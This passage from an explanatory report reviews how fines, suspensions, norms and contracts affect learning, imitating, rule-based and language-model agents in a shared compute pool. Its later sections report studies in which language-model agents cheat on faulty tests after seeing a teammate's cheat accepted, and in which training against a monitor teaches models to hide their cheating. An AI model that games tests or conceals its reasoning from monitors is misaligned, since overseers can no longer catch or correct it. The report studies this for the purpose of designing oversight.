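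Later researchers questioned whether price-setting learners respond to threats at all. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and others, one of two trained programs cut its price, the other followed, and both then returned to high prices. The researchers interpreted this as a punishment that deterred undercutting. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same simulated market and then switched learning off. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as the earlier interpretation would predict. But the best multi-round departure from the high price would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. The agents had not found such plans because they explored less as training went on. They also responded to a rival's price increase much as they did to a cut.

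Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then matched each agent with a scripted opponent that kept its price high until someone undercut it, then kept it low permanently. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut this opponent within four rounds and never went back to cooperating. They had not met it in training, so their estimates did not account for its threat. Learning was switched off, so the test did not measure how quickly they would have adapted. But many owners train an agent elsewhere and deploy it unchanged, and such an agent is likely to respond to the penalties it was trained on, not the ones now in force.

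### Taboos that bring a penalty forward

A norm can help agents learn by penalizing an action early when its natural consequences come late. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, gathered berries (*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, 2022). Each berry was worth 4 points, but one type was poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point for every further berry.

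Agents could fire a beam that took 35 points from the target, but the agent that fired it lost 20. One version of the world had no rules, another had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a third added a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry. When an agent broke a taboo, the others saw it change colour, but it could not see the change itself. An agent that used the beam to punish it gained 15 points instead of losing 20.

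An earlier manuscript of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), gives detailed results for 15 populations in each version with a taboo. Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was one, they first stopped punishing innocent agents, then became better at punishing violators, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries. In the version with a single taboo, populations that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79).

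Adding the silly rule further reduced the time agents spent poisoned. It also raised total rewards, but only in the middle stages of training. Köster and colleagues explain that the extra violations gave agents more practice at punishing, a skill that applies to any rule. In the first version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the benefit tended to be greater when the poison took longer to act or there were more types of berry, though it did not rise steadily.

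This evidence gives the pool's operator no good reason to add pointless rules. The operator's penalties are automatic, so it has no enforcers to train, and even a justified punishment took 20 points from the simulated group. Learners began to comply only after enforcement had become reliable, which is a more useful finding for an operator.

### Learning from other agents' penalties

Agents would need to commit fewer violations themselves if they could also learn from the penalties others receive. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave agents a public record of who had punished whom and in what circumstances. Each agent trained a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved, to predict what the group would punish. The agent received a small extra reward for punishing in line with that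 prediction and a penalty for punishing against it.

In one game, the agents did best if they all planted the same colour of berry. In another, they had to concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in both games. In the pollution game, agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier but worse than those with the public record.

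Public sanctions can also entrench a poor norm. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because early punishments happened to favour them. In the pollution game, the gains faded when the classifiers kept learning throughout training. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once agents stopped misbehaving, the classifiers had no new examples and may have forgotten what to punish. They avoided this by freezing the classifiers partway through.

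Agents can learn what a norm requires without seeing any penalties. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), newcomers inferred norms by watching experienced agents. But the simulated agents complied with whatever norms they inferred, so the study does not address what would motivate a selfish agent to comply.

### Agents that copy successful neighbours

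Suppose each agent in the pool compares its latest income with that of one other agent and copies whichever behaviour earned more. A compliant agent earns 5 credits, and a violator earns 15 unless the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches one violator in four, the other three look more successful than a compliant agent, however large the fine. Compliance can spread only if the detection probability is above one half.

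The size of the fine starts to matter if agents compare income over ten rounds. With a fine of 48 credits, a violator still earns more than a compliant agent 53% of the time. That share drops to 24% with a fine of 60, and to 6% with any fine above 100.

Many evolutionary models assume instead that a behaviour spreads according to its average advantage. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, a defector earns 1 point more than a plain cooperator before any penalties. Suppose an authority fines defectors θ points, and a share *z* of the population consists of peer punishers who each take *h* points from a defector they meet. If nobody hands out rewards, defectors lose ground to plain cooperators when

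θ + *hz* > 1.

Without peer punishers, a fine below 1 point only slows the spread of defection. If a fifth of the population punishes and each punisher takes 3 points, an official fine of just over 0.4 is enough to reverse it.

### Fines and exclusion among imitators

A fine reduces a violator's income for one round, whereas a suspension keeps it at zero for many. An agent that always exceeds its quota has about four active rounds between suspensions of *n* rounds, so it earns 15 credits in about 4 / (4 + *n*) of all rounds. The table shows the conditions under which compliance spreads in the pool.

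| What imitators compare | Fine | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the latest round | No fine is large enough | At least 5 rounds |
| Long-run average income | More than 40 credits | At least 9 rounds |

Imitators respond to suspensions shorter than the 21 rounds a calculating agent needed, because they compare what others have already earned, without discounting it.

Exclusion has this advantage only if imitators can see the excluded agents. If the platform hides suspended accounts, every violator they can see earns 15 credits. Expulsion removes the violator, so other agents can no longer copy it. A violator then lasts four rounds on average, and violations die out unless each violator attracts more than one imitator in that time.

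Exclusion can also benefit the member that imposes it, so second-order free-riding is weaker than under fines, though it does not disappear. Suppose four of five members each contribute 1 point to a fund, which is tripled and divided equally among all five. Each contributor gains 1.4 points and the free rider gains 2.4. If one contributor pays 0.5 points to exclude the free rider, the fund is divided among four and that contributor gains 1.5. Spending the same amount on a fine would leave that contributor with 0.9. But the other contributors gain 2 points without paying for the exclusion, so imitators would copy them.

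### Agents with fixed priorities

Belief-desire-intention agents choose actions by reasoning about what they believe, what they want, and which plans they have committed to. Yan and colleagues review several designs that also include norms. One, BOID, adds obligations and resolves conflicts by a fixed order of priority. A "selfish" BOID agent puts its desires first, and a "socially responsible" one puts its obligations first. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of raising a fine.

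| Design | How the agent treats a norm | Effect of a larger fine |
|---|---|---|
| BOID, desires first | Ignores an obligation that conflicts with a desire | None, unless keeping credits is a high-ranking desire |
| BOID, obligations first | Gives up a desire that conflicts with an obligation | None, because it complies anyway |
| NoA and NBDI | Filter out actions or desires that break norms they have adopted | None for adopted norms |
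| Nu-BDI | Chooses the plan that breaks norms least | None, unless the ranking of plans includes the fine |
| EMIL-A | Keeps track of how prominent a norm seems in its group | Indirect, if enforcement makes the norm more prominent |

Even an agent that wants to keep its money may ignore a fine. Suppose its first priority is to keep at least 100 credits, its second is to finish jobs quickly, and its last is to obey the quota. It starts with 500 credits. Under a 40-credit fine, exceeding the quota still earns it an average of 5 credits a round, so its balance almost never falls near 100. Constant violations lose money only if the fine exceeds 60 credits.

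Other designs respond more to the message a sanction carries than to its size. AORTA, another system in the review, forms a belief that a violation has occurred as soon as it has the evidence, and that belief can trigger a new plan. A notice it can read may therefore change its behaviour when a deduction without notice would not. The simulated agents in *Punish and Voice* resemble those described earlier, which complied more when a penalty also signalled that a norm existed.

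### What each kind of agent needs from a penalty

To deter a calculating agent, a penalty must be large enough given the chance of detection. A learner must be penalised often and soon after each violation, and an imitator must see that violators earn less. For an agent with fixed priorities, the penalty must affect one of its high-ranking goals or be one that its rules recognise. If no such penalty exists, the operator can only contain the agent, for example with a hard cap.

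An operator that doesn't know which kinds of agent it has admitted can influence the first three kinds by checking more often. If the pool's detection probability rose to 0.6, an immediate, public fine of 20 credits would deter calculating agents, penalize learners for most violations, and make most violators look less successful than compliant agents. The extra checks would raise monitoring costs from 0.5 to 1.2 credits per agent per round.

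## How language-model agents respond to sanctions

Frequent checks work on calculators, learners and imitators because a penalty affects their decisions in some way. A penalty may not affect a language-model agent's decisions at all, because the model produces each one from the text it receives at that moment, known as its context. If the compute pool's operator deducts 40 credits from an account balance that never appears in the context, the deduction cannot influence the agent's next choice.

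### How a penalty can reach the agent

A penalty can influence a language-model agent through its context, through notes it keeps between sessions, or through further training, which changes the model itself. It can also restrict what the agent can do, or lead the owner to intervene.

| Route | Example in the pool | Who has to act | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A notice that the last violation cost 40 credits | The operator, and the owner's software that passes the notice on | Until the session ends or the text drops out of the context |
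| Memory | A saved note about the fine | The agent's own software | As long as the agent keeps and rereads the note |
| Further training | A lower reward for runs that led to fines | The owner or the model's developer | Until later training changes the model again |
| Restricted access | A suspension or a hard cap | The operator alone | Until the operator lifts it |
| Owner's reaction | A new instruction to respect the quota | The owner | Until the owner changes the instruction |

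The operator fully controls only the restriction. Everything else depends on how someone outside the pool built the agent, or whether that person is paying attention.

### Agents that do not remember

Because many agents keep no memory between sessions, Johnson gives sanctions two functions. They deter attentive owners and agents that do remember, and they limit the harm the rest can do. A rate limit, for example, slows down an agent that could otherwise produce harmful contributions with almost no effort.

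An agent without memory can still weigh the threat of a fine if its instructions state the amount and the probability of detection every time. But it cannot learn from its own penalties or keep track of its place on a scale of graduated penalties.

The penalties rose from a warning to a fine of 20 credits, a fine of 40 and then expulsion. A calculating agent that knew its record stopped after two detections, or eight violations on average. An agent that calculated equally well but always assumed its record was clean would expect only a warning, so it would continue until the fourth detection got it expelled, after 16 violations on average. Showing this agent its record before each decision would halve its violations. Under a flat fine of just over 40 credits, it would not need to know its record, because the best decision would be the same whatever it had done before.

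Under Johnson's protocol, ignorance of a penalty is no defence, because agents and their owners can look up their standing. Being able to look it up may make a penalty fairer, but it does not ensure that the agent checks. An operator that wants to deter an agent should send it its standing with each decision it has to make, as the governance-graph experiment did by sending notices to firms every round.

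An attentive owner can make up for the agent's lack of memory by adding a line to its instructions, which can change the behaviour of every copy from its next session. The owner will probably notice a suspension sooner than a fine, because the agent's jobs stop. Johnson also points to rules such as the EU's AI Act, under which whoever deploys an AI system is responsible for its behaviour. But an owner who gains more from the extra processor time than the fines cost will leave the instructions as they are, so the penalty still has to outweigh the owner's gain.

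### Stated punishments and simulated offenders

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, tested whether the description of a penalty affects a model's choices by varying the description and keeping everything else the same. They used 10,000 simulated people, each with a profile that included age, sex, education, income and drug use, drawn to match the statistics of a real country. The model read the profile and a tempting situation, such as passing a shop window with a luxury handbag the person could not afford. It then chose among three actions, at least one of them illegal. Some prompts also described the punishment, at one of six levels, from no legal consequences to more than seven years in prison.

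When the prompt to Qwen2.5-72B did not mention punishment, 1.2% of the people it simulated for one developed country stole a bag. Theft, assault and selling sex all rose sharply when the prompt stated that offenders faced no consequences, and fell as the stated punishment became more severe. At the fourth level of punishment, which for theft meant one to two years in prison and a large fine, none of the simulated people committed any of the three offences. Simulations of three other countries showed a similar decline.

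The description clearly changed the choices, but the experiment does not show how the model weighs risk. The prompts gave no probability of being caught, and some of the wording mixed the severity of punishment with its certainty, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The drop to zero is also suspicious, because real people steal in places where theft can lead to a year in prison, and Nagin found that longer sentences deter them only weakly. The model either treated the stated punishment as nearly certain or overestimated how much people fear it.

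### Playing a person and pursuing a task

Wang and colleagues instructed the model to act as a "character simulation system" and give the described person's most likely decision. Its answer is therefore a prediction about somebody else, and it seems to rest heavily on stereotypes. In the results for the same developed country, 4.4% of the drug users stole the bag and none of the other people did. Among those with a gang background, 41% stole it.

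An agent in the compute pool is instructed to finish jobs, not to predict how a typical person would respond to the threat of a fine. A model could correctly predict that a fine would deter most people and still exceed the quota, because its instructions give it no reason to avoid losing credits.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues resembles the pool more closely. One agent ran a company in an isolated town with the goal of maximising its capital, and three others worked for it. A language model also wrote the laws and judged the lawsuits. When new laws or higher fines closed off one way of exploiting the workers, the company turned to others that the law did not yet cover, such as cutting safety spending instead of wages. An agent in the pool might likewise respond to a fine on processor time by filling up the shared memory. The simulations covered only four months of town life,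 and Wang and colleagues ran each version six times.

### Do agents weigh the odds?

More recently, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured how current models respond to a probability of loss. Each of six players received 40 units to keep or pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool missed its target of 120 units, every player lost all remaining savings with probability *p*. A group that exactly meets the target keeps an average of 20 units per player. A group that pays nothing keeps an average of 36 when *p* is 0.1 and 4 when *p* is 0.9. A group therefore gets the highest average payoff by paying nothing at low risk and exactly meeting the target at high risk.

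Under the basic prompt, four of the five models paid about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and the money achieved nothing. Huynh and colleagues then removed the prompt's moral language and stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average payment per player.

| Model | Basic prompt, *p* = 0 | Goal stated, *p* = 0 | Goal stated, *p* = 0.1 | Goal stated, *p* = 0.9 |
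|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With a stated goal, Claude and Gemini responded to whether there was a risk, but not to its size. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the full share at high risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which strategy paid better, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk. Under the basic prompt, however, they paid the same amount whatever the risk, so ignorance of the better strategy does not explain their behavior. Extreme caution could explain paying at a 10% risk, but not at zero risk.

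The loss in this game was an accident that struck the whole group, so it was not a sanction. But if agents treat fines in the same way, the operator of the pool cannot rely on the condition *pF* ≥ *g*. An agent that reacts only to the existence of a penalty might obey the rule when the fine is 10 credits, which would not deter an agent that weighs the expected fine against the gain. Another might ignore a fine of 100. The operator would have to test each model's behavior, because its correct answers to questions about penalties are a poor guide to what it will do.

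### Punishment that did not raise contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 in a public goods game much like Fehr and Gächter's. Size is measured in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. As in their game, groups of four played ten rounds, and each member had 20 tokens per round. In one version, members could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. Among people, this option raised final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2.

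| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token the target contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

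Contributions fell slightly at every model size. This was partly because, as the last column shows, agents at three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low contributors, which gave nobody a reason to contribute. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. Losing tokens to punishment hardly changed how likely an agent was to punish in the next round, so revenge does not explain the punishment of high contributors. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

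The agents may not have known about the threat of punishment. The prompts that Teo prints for the contribution decision describe the pot and the earlier rounds but do not mention that punishment follows. If the punishment runs used the same wording, an agent could at most have noticed that its earnings were lower than they should have been. Some intended penalties also never took effect, because the program recorded a zero when it could not read an agent's punishment decision.

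All six models are small by current standards and come from one family, and they showed little sign of adjusting to events during the game. Their contributions stayed level or rose where people's declined, and even the 32-billion-parameter model usually kept contributing in a round announced as the last. Teo notes that other researchers have seen larger models stop cooperating at that point. The result is therefore a warning about cheap agents running on small models, but it is weak evidence about stronger ones.

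Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied larger models that shared a fishery and could punish one another. Groups that could neither vote on a shared norm nor see how their peers were doing lasted 16 rounds on average, out of a possible 50. Groups that could vote but not see their peers' results lasted 27. Both kinds of group could punish in the same way, so agreeing on a norm and putting it into every agent's context helped without any change in the penalties. They tested removing punishment only on simple rule-following agents, whose cooperation then collapsed sooner.

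### Eight sets of rules in one market

Few experiments compare different sanctions under the same conditions. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, ran a market of 18 agents for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules. All the agents used the model DeepSeek-V3. They were instructed to maximise their own total payoff and had no obligation to cooperate. Each agent could produce one of three goods, which reduced its payoff by 1 per unit, and gained 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumed, so it had to trade. An agent could also cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. Under all eight sets of rules, agents could send messages, warn others publicly and see how past partners had behaved.

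After round 50, Ng and Shen added 4 agents programmed to always cheat. They added another 4 after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. The table shows the payoff of the average honest agent.

| Rules added to the basic market | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: a neutral program carries out a trade if both sides delegate it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Link-cutting: agents drop trading partners and request new ones, guided by public scores | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
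| Governance: a regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None: communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts: a party that fails to deliver pays the other 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation: a public moving-average score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints: victims pay 1 to file, and a guilty party pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions: agents pay 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

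Mediation is a voluntary form of regimentation, since neither side can cheat once both have delegated to the mediator. Agents used it for 58% of trades. It was the only arrangement under which honest agents' earnings rose every period, even as cheats grew to nearly half the market.

The regulator used a ladder of penalties adapted from the governance-graph experiment: a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, then a three-round suspension. Honest agents did exactly as well with the regulator as without it in the first 50 rounds, and 13% better in the last 50. The regulator could not deter the programmed cheats, so it presumably helped by suspending them. An agent could cheat in two trades out of five without triggering the regulator's main test, and a calculating agent would have exploited this.

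The reputation score used the same formula as the compute pool's. Agents did slightly worse with it than without it, perhaps because they already knew their partners' histories. They did much better when they had scores and could also drop a partner, which fits the earlier finding that a score penalises an agent only when others act on it. The rule for dropping partners comes from RepuNet.

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result of costly sanctions to second-order free-riding, but a likelier cause is that honest agents punished one another, which destroyed four units in total for every unit spent. Reluctance to punish cannot explain why this market did worse than one with no sanctions, because the two should have earned about the same if nobody had paid to punish. The gap was also already there in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats had arrived. Language-model agents are often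 reluctant to penalise others, however. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, found that agents governing a fishery passed only 1.6% of proposed laws whose preview named a member to exile.

The complaint system has a similar puzzle. A victim who won received 3 in compensation, a profit of 2 after the filing fee of 1, and one who lost paid a further fine of 2, for a total loss of 3. Filing was therefore profitable on average if the chance of winning was above 60%, and a true complaint should have been safe because the judge checked a public record of trades. Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine still deterred agents from filing. That explains why cheats escaped punishment, but again not why honest agents earned 30% less than they did without the system.

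Each set of rules had only one run, with one model, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The ranking also reflects a market whose worst offenders ignored every penalty. Fines would have been more likely to work against cheats that could weigh the penalty against the gain.

### Consequences that are certain

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four short games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. All six consistently defected when they played a game once with no added rules. The study compared four arrangements for restoring cooperation: contracts, mediation, repeating the game, and letting players see a partner's past conduct. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repeating the game also helped, but much less when partners varied.

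A contract in this experiment is a payment between players that depends on what they do. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If each player signs a contract to pay the other *t* for defecting, then defecting against a cooperator brings 3 − *t*, while cooperating brings 2. Against a defector, the two payments cancel and defecting brings 1, while cooperating brings *t*. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the other player does, provided *t* is above 1. This is the familiar condition *F* ≥ *g* / *p*, with a gain of 1 and certain enforcement.

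In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so they seem able to respond to a penalty when the prompt states it explicitly and it is certain to follow. This is compatible with the results of Huynh and colleagues, where the loss depended on chance and the basic prompt never stated the player's goal.

Contracts did much worse in Ng and Shen's market, where agents had to propose, review and sign one before every delivery. Agents rejected 723 of the 4,817 proposed contracts and let another 725 lapse. In 21% of the 3,330 contracts that came due, one party broke the agreement. A penalty clause that works in a one-step game can deter honest agents when it adds several steps and a new risk to each deal.

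### When other agents see the violation

Agents that share a workspace can also see how the system treats a teammate's violation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions prohibited, but they could also report the fault. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

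Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and let through only one of 172 cheats. Even so, of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. These agents differ from the imitators described earlier, who copied only what had succeeded.

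One explanation is that agents learned how to cheat from the record. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the first code they had seen pass. An operator that publishes its sanctions should therefore state which norm was broken and what the penalty was, but not how the agent broke it.

Rejection was also a weak sanction, because a cheat lost only the acceptance of its work. Under the automatic tests, honest code that failed the faulty test received the same label. A penalty that falls equally on honest and dishonest agents gives them no reason to be honest, as in the pool when the rate of wrongful penalties *q* equals the detection probability *p*. The experiments therefore do not show that a fine or a suspension would have failed to stop the spread.

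Warnings worked better than rejection if nobody had already accepted the cheat. With one cheat in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 12, and with two such messages, to 2. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Operators should therefore respond before a violation appears to have succeeded, which is another reason to avoid long delays.

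Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat also had more effect within one conversation than when it was passed on through notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If notes preserve the effect of a penalty just as poorly, an owner cannot rely on an agent's saved summary to prevent further violations, and would do better to write the rule into its instructions.

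### Penalties during training

Training can make a penalty's effect last, but it may teach a model to hide cheating instead of stopping. Vaid reviews an experiment by Baker and others in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. Mitrani Hadida and others found that models also learned to hide their cheating when training penalised only their final actions, and that the hidden cheating carried over to new tasks.

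A fine in the pool could have the same effect if the owner retrains an agent to avoid fines. The training would reward staying within the quota, but it would equally reward any trick that kept the monitor from detecting an excess. The monitor should therefore measure processor use directly instead of relying on the agent's reports. The operator should also test a retrained agent with checks that were not used in its training.
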